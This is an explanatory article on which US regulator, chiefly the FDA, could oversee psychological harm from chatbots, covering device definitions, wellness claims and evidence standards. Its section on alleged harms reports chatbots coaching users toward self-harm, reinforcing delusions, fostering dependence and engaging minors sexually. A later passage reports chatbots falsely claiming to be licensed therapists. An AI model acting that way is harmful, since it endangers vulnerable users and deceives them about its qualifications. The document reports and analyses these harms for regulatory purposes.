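# Which existing product safety regulator could cover psychological harm from chatbots

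## Chatbots, psychological harm and what a product safety regulator does

A chatbot is a program that converses with its user in ordinary language, by text or voice. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. People use chatbots for recipes, code and homework, and many also talk to them about loneliness, panic or thoughts of suicide. Since 2024, users, bereaved families and state governments have sued chatbot makers, alleging that such conversations made people ill or contributed to their deaths.

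Product safety law covers goods that injure their users, but it is unsettled whether that includes a chatbot that harms someone's mental health through conversation. This is partly because legislators wrote the main statutes for medicines, household goods and false advertising, and gave each to a different agency. Three US federal agencies have the closest claim. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a regulatory role since 1906, when Congress legislated against adulterated food and mislabelled medicines, and medical devices came fully under its review in 1976. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972, after a national inquiry found that household products injured millions of Americans a year and that federal law covered them only piecemeal. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition by the great trusts,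 and since 1938 its mandate has also covered practices that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. The EU, Britain, Australia and Canada have their own regulators and divide responsibilities differently.

### Four kinds of product

Much of the law turns on what a maker sells a product for, so it helps to sort chatbots the same way.

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI system sold for any task. Some people use it for emotional support, but its maker does not sell it as a treatment. A companion chatbot is designed or marketed as a friend, partner or character with whom the user keeps up a relationship. On Character.AI, for example, people talk to invented personalities. When the FTC opened an inquiry into such products in September 2025, it said that chatbots are generally designed to communicate "like a friend or confidant", and that this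 may lead people, especially children and teenagers, to trust them.

A wellness app is marketed for stress, mood, sleep or habits without reference to a disease. It may contain a chatbot or only a simple tool such as a breathing timer. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, puts the number of apps for monitoring and supporting mental health in the tens of thousands. Most of those on sale are consumer wellness apps that the FDA has never reviewed, and the agency acknowledges that users may not know the difference between these and medical devices.

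A therapy chatbot is marketed to diagnose or treat a named psychiatric condition. The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a language model, for adults with major depressive disorder. Therabot is a real product of roughly this type. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), which argues for lawsuits against AI developers, reports that Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot on 106 adults diagnosed with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder.

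The same language model can underlie a general-purpose assistant, an affectionate character, a sleep coach and a treatment for depression. Its developer might license it to four businesses, each of which builds its own app, writes its own advertising and gives the model standing instructions that the user does not see. These instructions set the chatbot's name, its manner and the subjects it should steer towards or away from. A person who typed that they could not sleep and felt worthless might get much the same reply from any of the four products. The legal position of each could still be quite different, even though the underlying software is identical. The FDA acknowledges this difficulty for medical devices, which may depend on a general model that is not itself a medical device and that changes rapidly.

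Users also move products across these lines without the maker's help. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covered American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 64% Gemini, but only 8% had used Character.AI. About a fifth had given their chatbot a name, and 16% had customised its personality. So most of what looks like companionship takes place on products not sold as companions. On the medical side, "mental-health-adjacent use" here means using a chatbot for distress, loneliness or a mental disorder when its maker makes no medical claim.

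### How many people use chatbots for support

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg. Published figures for how many of those people want emotional support from it differ by a factor of nearly three.

The most careful estimate for American adults comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. It found that 49% of adults use chatbots, 10% use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. Ten percent of the country's some 265 million adults is more than 25 million people. Among adults under 30, one in five seek emotional support from chatbots. ChatGPT again dominates, with 44% of adults using it, compared with 3% for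 Character.AI.

Elon University's headline figure is far higher than Pew's, at 27% of adult internet users, mostly because Elon used a broader definition. It counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was amusing themselves. Only 20% of this group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Pew's narrower question is the better guide to how many people might suffer the harms discussed here.

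Other surveys cover only chatbot users, not the whole population. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Pew's equivalent figure among chatbot users is 20%. In the study Gawel reports, the share rose to almost half among users with severe psychological distress. That figure matters more to a regulator than the average, because it suggests that the people most likely to confide in a chatbot are also those a bad answer could hurt most.

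Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is rising quickly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. It found that 19.2%, or an estimated 8.2 million people nationally, had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a mental health professional. TechCrunch's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* reports a lower Pew figure, 12%, for teenagers alone.

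### The harms alleged

Most of the allegations come from lawsuits. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, noted that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not be counted as eight independent investigations. Private claimants have made similar accusations. Both kinds of complaint set out what the claimant hopes to prove. The alleged harms fall into five groups.

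- Encouragement of self-harm. The states allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026); families have sued over the deaths of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT and, in a case that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, a 15-year-old.
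- Reinforced delusions. Advocate Magazine recounts the case of an accountant with no history of mental illness who became convinced, after long exchanges with ChatGPT, that the world around him was false, and who ended up in hospital. Some people call such episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis.
- Emotional dependence. The allegation is that a chatbot which is always available and nearly always agreeable becomes a person's main confidant, so that they withdraw from family and friends and cannot easily stop.
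- Sexualised contact with minors. The Washington Times (2025) reported that sexual or romantic role-play was the commonest use of AI companions among teenagers tracked by Aura, a parental monitoring app, whose customers may well not be typical families.
- Worsened anxiety or sleep. Advocate Magazine's article lists aggravated anxiety and depression, disturbed sleep and social withdrawal among the effects that users report, and argues that people should be able to sue over these as well as over deaths.

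These injuries differ in ways that matter legally. A death is an injury under any statute. A psychotic episode that ends in hospital leaves medical records and a diagnosis. Dependence and poor sleep may affect many more people, but they can be hard to distinguish from ordinary unhappiness, and people can have them without seeing a doctor. "Psychological harm" here covers the whole range, and each law sets its own threshold within that range.

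### Remit, hazard and evidence

Whatever the statute, a safety regulator that receives a complaint about a product must decide whether the product is within its remit, whether it poses a hazard, and whether there is enough evidence to act. All three questions are harder to answer for a chatbot than for a kettle whose handle comes off. The regulator can settle the kettle case quickly because a kettle is a household product, boiling water scalds, and an engineer can test the handle.

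An agency's remit depends on how the law defines what it regulates, such as "devices", "consumer products" or "commerce". An agency that acts outside that definition can expect to lose in court, however dangerous the product. The FDA's definition depends on intended use, meaning the purpose attributed to the product's maker, so the same model can be a medical device in one app and not in another. Even when a product is within its remit, a regulator may use enforcement discretion, which means announcing that it will not enforce requirements that legally apply. The FDA does this for some software it considers low risk.

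A hazard is a feature of the product that could injure someone. The regulator must decide whether its law covers that kind of injury, and then whether the product or the user's circumstances caused it. Possible hazards in a chatbot include a tendency to agree with the user, a design that prolongs conversation and a failure to respond properly to signs of crisis. None of these is a defect in the way a loose handle is. People like chatbots partly because they are agreeable, and the same reply might comfort one user and feed another's delusion.

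A regulator may be able to open an investigation after a single well-documented death, but to ban or recall a product it normally needs evidence that the product caused the injury and could cause more. Causation is especially hard to establish for chatbots because distressed people seek them out. If heavy users are lonelier or more anxious than others, the chatbot may have made them so, or they may have started using it because they already felt that way. How thoroughly a regulator has to prove causation depends on its statute and on whether it is assessing the product before or after it goes on sale.

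### Before sale and after

In premarket review, a regulator examines a product before anyone may sell it. This puts the burden of proof on the maker, who must show that the product is safe enough and, for medical products, that it works. The FDA requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness for high-risk medical devices and has lighter routes for lower-risk ones. As of November 2025, it had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Most consumer goods never face such a review, so a company can put a chair or a chatbot on the market without prior approval unless a special regime applies.

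Postmarket powers are the ones a regulator uses once a product is on sale: incident reports, investigations, recalls, orders and fines. At this stage the burden of proof usually shifts to the agency, which has to learn of a problem and then show that something is wrong. Makers of medical devices must report certain adverse events to the FDA, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily, but both kinds of report depend on someone connecting the injury with the product. RAND found that 63% of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told no one. A parent or doctor who doesn't know about the conversations can't report them, so few reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

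Chatbots complicate both review before sale and correction after it. A maker can replace the model behind an app overnight, so a review completed in March may describe a product that no longer exists in June. The same feature makes correction after sale unusually easy, at least technically, because a company can change every copy at once without customers having to return anything.

Regulators can use some powers only to gather information. In September 2025, the FTC used one to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. The provision it used is for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The answers may lead to a case, but the orders did not require any company to change its product.

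### Regulators and courts

A regulator tries to prevent injuries to the public. It may act before anyone has been hurt, but only within the powers its statute gives it. A court hearing a claim for damages decides whether the defendant wrongfully injured the claimant and how much money would compensate for the injury. An injured user can therefore bring a claim for negligence or a defective product without finding an agency whose remit covers the harm. A settlement can end that claim without any finding about whether the product is safe for others.

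Liability law and product safety law can also define the same word differently. Advocate Magazine reports that a federal court in Florida accepted in 2025 that Character.AI's service counts as a product under liability law. That decision helps people who want to sue, but it does not make the service a "consumer product" under the CPSC's statute, which has its own definition.

State attorneys general fall between the two. They sue for their residents and can seek penalties and court orders that change how a company behaves, but they must persuade a judge and cannot review a product before it is sold. Their cases can still have large consequences. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that the states' suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety on social media.

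## How the FDA decides whether a chatbot is a medical device

The FDA's device powers cover a chatbot only if it is a medical device. Under the law Congress passed, that depends mostly on what the maker intends the product to do. The agency asks whether the product meets the statutory definition, whether Congress has excluded that kind of software, and whether the agency itself has chosen not to regulate such products. The FDA has no device powers over software that Congress excluded, but it could later decide to regulate software it has chosen to leave alone, because that software is still a device.

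### The statutory definition

In section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, Congress defined a device as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" or similar article that meets one of three clauses. Clause A covers articles in the official drug compendia and does not apply to chatbots. The FDA applies the definition to software, although the listed nouns suggest physical objects. Congress in effect accepted this in 2016 when it excluded certain software from the definition, since the exclusion would have been pointless if no software could be a device.

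Clause B covers an article intended to diagnose "disease or other conditions", or to prevent, relieve, treat or cure disease. Psychiatric illness counts as disease. For its November 2025 advisory meeting, the FDA defined mental illness as any disorder that meets the definition in DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, from panic disorder to opioid addiction. Clause B plainly covers a chatbot that its maker sells to treat major depression, but not one that its maker sells to cheer people up after a bad week, because feeling low after a bad week is not a disease.

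Clause C covers an article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", so long as it does not work mainly by chemical action, as a drug does. It does not mention disease. Read literally, it might cover anything meant to change a person's sleep, attention or mood. In cases the FDA collected in the Federal Register (2021), courts let the agency treat laughing gas and synthetic marijuana as drugs because sellers offered them for their effect on the mind, not to treat illness. So a mental effect can be enough when a substance produces it, but it is much less clear whether it is enough when a conversation does. A court might well hesitate to call consolation an effect on a bodily function, because the same reasoning would make novels and songs medical devices.

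### How the FDA works out intent

Both clauses depend on the word "intended". The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the online text of FDA regulation 21 CFR 801.4, equates intended use with the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. This means the purpose a reasonable outsider would infer from the evidence, whatever the company's executives privately had in mind. The evidence can be the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances of its distribution.

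Expressions include labels, advertisements and spoken or written statements by the company or its representatives. A name alone can raise the question of whether a product is a medical device. The FDA gives the example of the name "CardioCalm", which implies an effect on the heart. A chatbot called "PanicCure" would raise the same question.

The FDA explicitly added design to the rule in 2021, over industry objections, although it maintained that it had always considered design. One of its examples is a stent that the maker sizes for a use other than the one on the label. The closest equivalents in a chatbot would be a built-in depression questionnaire, a programme of sessions modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), or standing instructions to act as a therapist.

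A 1992 case about surgeons' gloves shows how circumstances can be evidence of intended use. The manufacturer argued that it did not intend its gloves for medical procedures. The court held that they were devices, noting that the manufacturer's only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use and that the cornstarch stored with them was a type used only with medical gloves.

Some companies and trade groups have argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of a product's intended use. The FDA rejects this, and most of the lower-court decisions it cites support the agency. The Supreme Court majority declined to decide the question in 2000, though four dissenting justices observed that the Act uses the word "intended" and not "claimed". Claims carry special weight when a product has no physiological effect of its own. In one case, honey became a drug only because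 its seller promoted it as a panacea. Chatbots may be closer to honey than to laughing gas in this respect, which would make their marketing matter more than the FDA's general statements suggest.

### What a maker's knowledge proves

Chatbot makers know that people confide in their products about mental illness, so it matters how far knowledge alone counts as evidence of intent. Under the regulation, intent may be shown by circumstances in which people use an article, with the maker's knowledge, for a purpose the maker neither labels nor advertises it for. But the FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using the device in that way.

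The proviso that knowledge alone is not enough covers only devices that the FDA has already approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or has exempted from premarket notification, and only their use by health care providers. It usually benefits companies when doctors also use their authorised devices for something else. In a footnote to the 2021 explanation, the FDA wrote that its position does not apply to products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use".

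The proviso therefore does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that has never been sold as a medical product, or a companion chatbot. Their makers' knowledge is evidence of intent, but the regulation does not settle whether it could be enough on its own. The FDA has explained that one piece of evidence may decide some cases while others need several, which leaves either answer possible. The agency's own examples usually involved more than knowledge. The laughing-gas sellers filled balloons in the car park of a rock concert, and a head shop sold the synthetic marijuana in packets marked as incense.

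Intended use can also change as a product passes between companies. Under the same regulation, a seller who intends a product for a different use than its supplier did must label it for the new use. If a start-up licenses a general language model and sells it as a treatment for panic disorder, the start-up has created a medical device, though the company that built the model has not necessarily done so.

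### The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software

In December 2016, Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act to remove several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The relevant exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(B), applies to a software function if its purpose is "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing, relieving, treating or curing a disease or condition. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's briefing, paraphrases this as software intended "solely" for a healthy lifestyle. The provision as quoted by the FDA does not include that word, but the requirement that the function be unrelated to disease has much the same effect.

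The exclusion applies to each function separately, so one app can contain both excluded software and a device. For example, an app's sleep diary might be excluded while its depression treatment is not.

The exclusion mainly benefits wellness apps. General-purpose chatbots may not need it, because their makers can argue that the products don't meet the definition of a medical device, and the FDA accepts that software can fall outside that definition without an express exclusion. Companion chatbots are harder to classify. Their makers may say they exist to relieve loneliness, which is not a psychiatric diagnosis. But the exclusion covers only functions unrelated to any "disease or condition", and loneliness might be a condition.

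### The wellness guidance and the wording of claims

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion and how it treats other low-risk wellness products. This guidance document replaced a 2019 version on 6 January 2026. Guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind the agency or anyone else. The policy covers products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low safety risk.

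The FDA allows makers two kinds of wellness claim. They can promise a general improvement in weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function, without mentioning any disease. Or they can mention a chronic disease, but only to claim that a healthy lifestyle choice "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it. The link between that choice and the disease must be generally accepted, as shown by peer-reviewed publications or statements from professional bodies.

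Small changes of wording can therefore move the same software across the line:

| Wellness claim | Medical claim | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Promotes relaxation and helps you manage stress" | "Helps treat an anxiety disorder" | Stress has become a diagnosis, and managing it has become treatment |
| "Boosts your self-esteem" | "Treats anorexia" | A general feeling has become a named eating disorder |
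| "Tracks your sleep trends" | "Treats your insomnia" | Recording has become treatment of a disorder |
| "Logs your sleep and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | "Logs your sleep and exercise to reduce your anxiety symptoms" | The maker now promises to relieve the condition itself |
| "Someone to talk to after a hard day" | "An AI therapist for your depression" | Company has become therapy for an illness |

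The wellness claims about stress, self-esteem, sleep and living well with anxiety follow the FDA's examples, as do the medical claims about anxiety disorders and anorexia. The other sentences are illustrations. "Someone to talk to" is hard to classify because neither companionship nor emotional support is on the FDA's list of wellness purposes. A maker might call it stress management or argue that companionship has no health purpose.

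The permission to mention a disease is of limited use to a chatbot maker. In the FDA's anxiety example, the software records sleep, work and exercise, and the benefit comes from accepted lifestyle choices. A claim that talking to a chatbot "may help living well with depression" would qualify only if it were generally accepted that talking to a chatbot is itself a healthy choice for depressed people, which is disputed.

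The two kinds of claim also differ legally. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* says that low-risk software with a purely general wellness purpose is excluded from the device definition, while low-risk software whose claims connect lifestyle to a disease gets only enforcement discretion.

### Whether a wellness chatbot is low risk

Under the guidance, a product is not low risk if it is invasive, is implanted, or involves "an intervention or technology" that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The FDA's examples of products that are not low risk are all physical: tanning lamps, implants, skin lasers, a brain stimulator and a fitness test that draws blood. Its examples of low-risk software include functions that play soothing music, log exercise or meals, or remind people to keep out of strong sun. The guidance gives no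 example of a chatbot and does not make clear whether a conversation that might deepen a user's delusion is a "technology that may pose a risk".

Speakers at the FDA's November 2025 advisory meeting disagreed about whether wellness chatbots can be kept separate from medical devices. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer app called Ash for stress and relationship problems, argued that generative wellness products can stay low risk under the existing guidance. When a panel member asked how the company keeps wellness apart from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated disclosures that Ash cannot diagnose and that users must combine it with professional care. The second disclosure could also count against his argument, since people who need professional care are not obviously using a wellness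 product. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, said at the meeting that the FDA's distinction between wellness and medical products is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

The FDA also recommends asking whether it already actively regulates products of the same type. It has a category for computerised behavioural therapy devices for psychiatric disorders, so a wellness chatbot that in practice delivers a course of CBT looks less like a low-risk product. Its maker would reply that a chatbot for everyday stress is a different type of product from one for psychiatric disorders.

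Section 520(o)(1)(B), as the FDA quotes it, contains no risk test. The FDA adds one in its guidance and applies it even to software that it then says is not a device. The maker of a chatbot intended only to support a healthy lifestyle could therefore argue that Congress excluded it from the definition of a device, however dangerous it was. To rebut that argument, the FDA would have to show a connection with disease.

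### What changed in January 2026

Most of the 2026 revision concerns wearables. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now expressly extends its general wellness policy to non-invasive products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure or blood glucose, under certain conditions. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* finds more flexibility in certain areas but no wholesale revision, although some commentators saw broad deregulation. Honigman's reading is probably right for chatbots, since the permitted and forbidden claims about stress and anxiety don't involve sensors.

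The FDA now lists features that take a product out of the wellness category, and it looks for them in the "user interface, or functionality" as well as in advertising. They include references to specific diseases, treatment guidance meant to direct medical management, and claims of clinical equivalence. A chatbot's replies are part of its functionality, so if the list applied to chatbots, an app advertised only for stress could lose wellness status by telling a user that their symptoms sounded like bipolar disorder and suggesting a treatment. But the list appears in a discussion of devices that measure the body, so it may not cover chatbots. A flat ban on naming diseases would also contradict the FDA's own example of software that "may help living well with anxiety", and the agency has not explained how to reconcile the two.

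### Devices the FDA chooses not to regulate

Some mental health software meets the definition of a medical device and is not covered by the exclusion, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA gave its advisers two examples. One is software that helps patients with diagnosed psychiatric conditions maintain their coping skills by offering a "skill of the day" they can open when their anxiety rises. The other gives people recovering from addiction educational information, reminders or motivational guidance. Both serve people who are or have been ill, and the FDA expressly treats the coping tool as a medical device, but it does not enforce its requirements for either because it considers them low risk.

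A chatbot could be riskier than a scripted tool that does the same job. A "skill of the day" tool can offer a technique, such as a breathing exercise, that someone wrote and checked beforehand. A language model might offer the same exercise and then answer the patient's next message with advice to stop taking lithium. The FDA says it aims to oversee device software that could endanger a patient if it failed to work as intended. By that standard, the two products deserve different treatment even if their makers describe them identically.

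Under its policy on low-risk wellness products, the FDA does not intend to examine whether these products are devices or whether they comply with the rules on registration, premarket notification, labelling, manufacturing quality and adverse event reporting. Adverse event reporting matters most for psychological harm, because a maker that relies on the policy has no reason to expect the FDA to insist on a report when a user ends up in hospital. The FDA notes that the policy is not a finding that any product is safe or effective.

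Makers first decide for themselves whether their product is a medical device. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. The article also describes a programme that exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent, so even software that openly delivers therapy may reach patients without this authorisation.

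### Does designing for emotional support show medical intent?

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to comfort people, measures how often they return to it when upset, and advertises it as always there for them. One could argue that this company has shown an intent to provide mental health care, whatever its terms of service say. Both the chatbot's design and the company's advertising would support that argument. The measurements would show that the company knows how people use the product, and the FDA counts internal memoranda about marketing and distribution as evidence of intent. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, made a related argument at the FDA meeting. She urged the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices because they often serve as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective.

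A company in this position will usually point first to its disclaimer, which is a weak defence on its own. Courts have disregarded "not for human consumption" on synthetic marijuana and "for research only" on a website selling steroids and the active ingredients of prescription drugs, because other evidence contradicted the labels. Those labels were shams, but a statement that a chatbot is not a therapist may be accurate, particularly if the chatbot also declines to diagnose people and its advertising is consistent with the disclaimer.

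A chatbot company's better defence is that its product is general purpose. The glove maker had one customer with one use for the gloves, whereas most people who use chatbots do not go to them for emotional support, according to Pew's survey. People also drink whisky to get over a bereavement, but nobody infers that the distiller is selling a treatment for depression. This defence works well for ChatGPT but much less well for a companion chatbot, whose whole purpose is the relationship with the user.

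Even so, proof that a company intended to comfort people would not be enough. Comfort is not treatment of a disease, so it would not satisfy clause B. Under clause C, the FDA would have to persuade a court that comfort affects a function of the body, and then show that the healthy-lifestyle exclusion does not apply. The FDA would have a stronger case with evidence that ties the product to illness, such as a built-in screening test for depression, instructions to conduct CBT sessions, or a sales presentation that promises employers fewer cases of anxiety disorder. Without such evidence, emotional support is probably too weak a basis for treating a companion chatbot as a device, and weaker still for a general-purpose one.

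Detecting suicidal messages and directing users to a crisis line might not count as evidence of a chatbot's intended use, even though it clearly shows that the company knows some users are ill. In the 2021 Federal Register explanation, the FDA considered a firm that sends health care providers safety warnings about an unapproved use of its drug, and concluded that such warnings are not relevant to intended use. The same reasoning ought to protect crisis safeguards in a chatbot, because otherwise a company could improve its legal position by not looking for users in danger.

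A chatbot can also make medical claims that nobody at the company approved. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas told the advisory committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. The regulation covers statements by the company "or their representatives", which does not obviously include statements a model generates. If the company wrote the therapist character, the claim is good evidence that it designed the chatbot to act as a therapist. If a user created the character, the FDA would have to rely on evidence that the company knew about it and kept offering it.

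### What the FDA has left undecided

The FDA has had two recent public occasions to say whether general-purpose and companion chatbots are medical devices, but it did not do so on either. At the start of the November 2025 meeting, the chair, Ami Bhatt, said the committee would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The meeting was about devices intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent mental health conditions.

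The discussion still came close to ordinary chatbots. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records how the agency altered its hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression step by step. The last version for adults was available without a prescription and both diagnosed and treated several conditions "related to sadness". Its user felt sad but had no diagnosis and had not seen a clinician. A ChatGPT user could fit the same description. The hypothetical product remained a device only because its maker still labelled it for diagnosis and treatment. The committee agreed that the wellness and medical categories need to be distinguishable, especially for children, but the FDA did not ask it where the boundary lies.

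The second occasion was a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes to grade risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that told a suicidal user what to do next would rank fairly high on the first measure and high on the second. But the scheme grades only products that are already devices, so a high score cannot bring a product within the FDA's remit.

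The FDA's discussion paper offers little help in deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device, which Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls a threshold issue for many developers. Covington notes that the FDA acknowledged various health uses of generative AI, "some or all of which" may not be the focus of its device oversight, but did not say which. The FDA also states that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers to adopt the approaches in it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the discussion paper consists largely of questions, 26 in all.

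The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for software functions outside the statutory definition. General-purpose chatbots would be the most prominent products to benefit from that change.

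As of early December 2026, no FDA guidance or warning letter classifying a general-purpose or companion chatbot as a device is publicly known. Covington says formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. For AI in medical devices more broadly, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, it made policy through decisions on individual products, and its view on chatbots may first appear in such a decision.

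## What evidence the FDA asks for once a chatbot is a device

How much evidence a maker needs before selling a chatbot as a medical device depends on the device's risk, whether something similar is already on sale, and which patients it is meant to treat. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental illness by September 2026, so a company must infer the standard from rules for simpler software, an outside panel's advice and a discussion paper full of questions.

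### Three classes and three routes to market

FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes how the agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices carry the lowest risk, and most need no premarket review. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and Class III devices carry the highest. Under general controls, which apply to all three classes unless a regulation exempts a device, makers must register, run a quality system, and report certain injuries and product problems. For Class II devices, the FDA may add special controls, which are requirements it writes for a particular type of device.

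| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), or premarket notification | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate |
| De Novo classification | Low to moderate risk, with no predicate | General and special controls are enough to assure safety and effectiveness |
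| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence |

A successful De Novo request creates a new device type. Later companies can cite the first device as their predicate, which spares them much of the work the first company had to do.

A chatbot for depression would probably struggle to use the 510(k) route. The maker could name an existing therapy app as its predicate, but the statute requires that any difference in technology not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A language model's ability to invent replies would probably raise such questions if the predicate app shows every patient the same lessons.

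UpDoc found one way around this with a diabetes app that the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by their own doctor. The agency put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. An insulin dose can be calculated separately from the conversation, but the design would be hard to copy in psychiatry because the conversation is most of the treatment in talking therapy.

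### Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness

Whatever the route, the FDA looks for "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under 21 CFR 860.7, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is for. Because the safety test weighs risks against benefits, the FDA could accept some risk of harm from a chatbot that relieved severe depression in many people, and refuse the same risk in one that helped little.

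The maker has to give the FDA "valid scientific evidence". Controlled trials are the best kind, but the FDA also accepts weaker studies and well-documented case histories. Isolated case reports don't qualify, although the FDA may use them to flag a device as possibly unsafe. The FDA could therefore question a chatbot's safety because of a few news stories about users who became psychotic, but it could not authorise one based on a few testimonials.

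How much a maker has to prove depends on which patients the device is for. Digital mental health devices have so far been for a specific condition, such as insomnia, and most need a prescription. To sell one over the counter, the maker must show that people can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber. The FDA notes that selling a cleared prescription device over the counter would probably require a new submission, because directions written for a clinician may not help a patient who is alone at home.

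### The rule for computerised behavioural therapy

The existing device category closest to a therapy chatbot is the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders", in 21 CFR 882.5801. The FDA created it in 2017 through its De Novo decision on reSET, an app for people in treatment for substance use disorder. Devices in this category are Class II, and their special controls are fairly short.

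The maker must supply clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder and show that the model remains valid as the device delivers it. It must document the software in detail, test it, analyse its hazards, and show that it carries out the therapy properly. The labelling must warn that the device is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication. Doctors must also get a summary of the clinical testing.

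Reviewers can check a scripted app by reading every lesson and comparing it with the treatment manual. A generative chatbot may never give the same session twice, so its maker would have to show that it keeps to the therapy in conversations nobody has written in advance. The FDA records that members of an earlier advisory panel, in 2024, suggested that a submission include estimates of how often the device makes things up and how serious its errors are, tests of whether its results are consistent, and stress testing. They also asked for information on the underlying model and its training data, but recognised that a company that licenses somebody else's model may not have much of it.

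The rule also covers only prescription devices that supplement outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision. The FDA's hypothetical chatbot for depression was a standalone treatment for adults who were not in therapy, so it would fall outside the rule however well it performed. A company selling such a product would most likely need a De Novo decision with new special controls, or premarket approval if the FDA judged the risk high.

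### Why a sham chatbot is hard to build

The FDA says that trials of digital mental health devices typically assign patients at random to the real device or to a control, which may be a sham or an active alternative, because people in mental health trials often improve on placebo. They may enter a trial when they feel at their worst, expect to get better, and benefit from the attention. The control should match the device in everything except the therapeutic element, with similar time spent, ease of use, graphics and content, so that patients can't tell which they have. The FDA also suggests testing whether this blinding works before the main trial starts.

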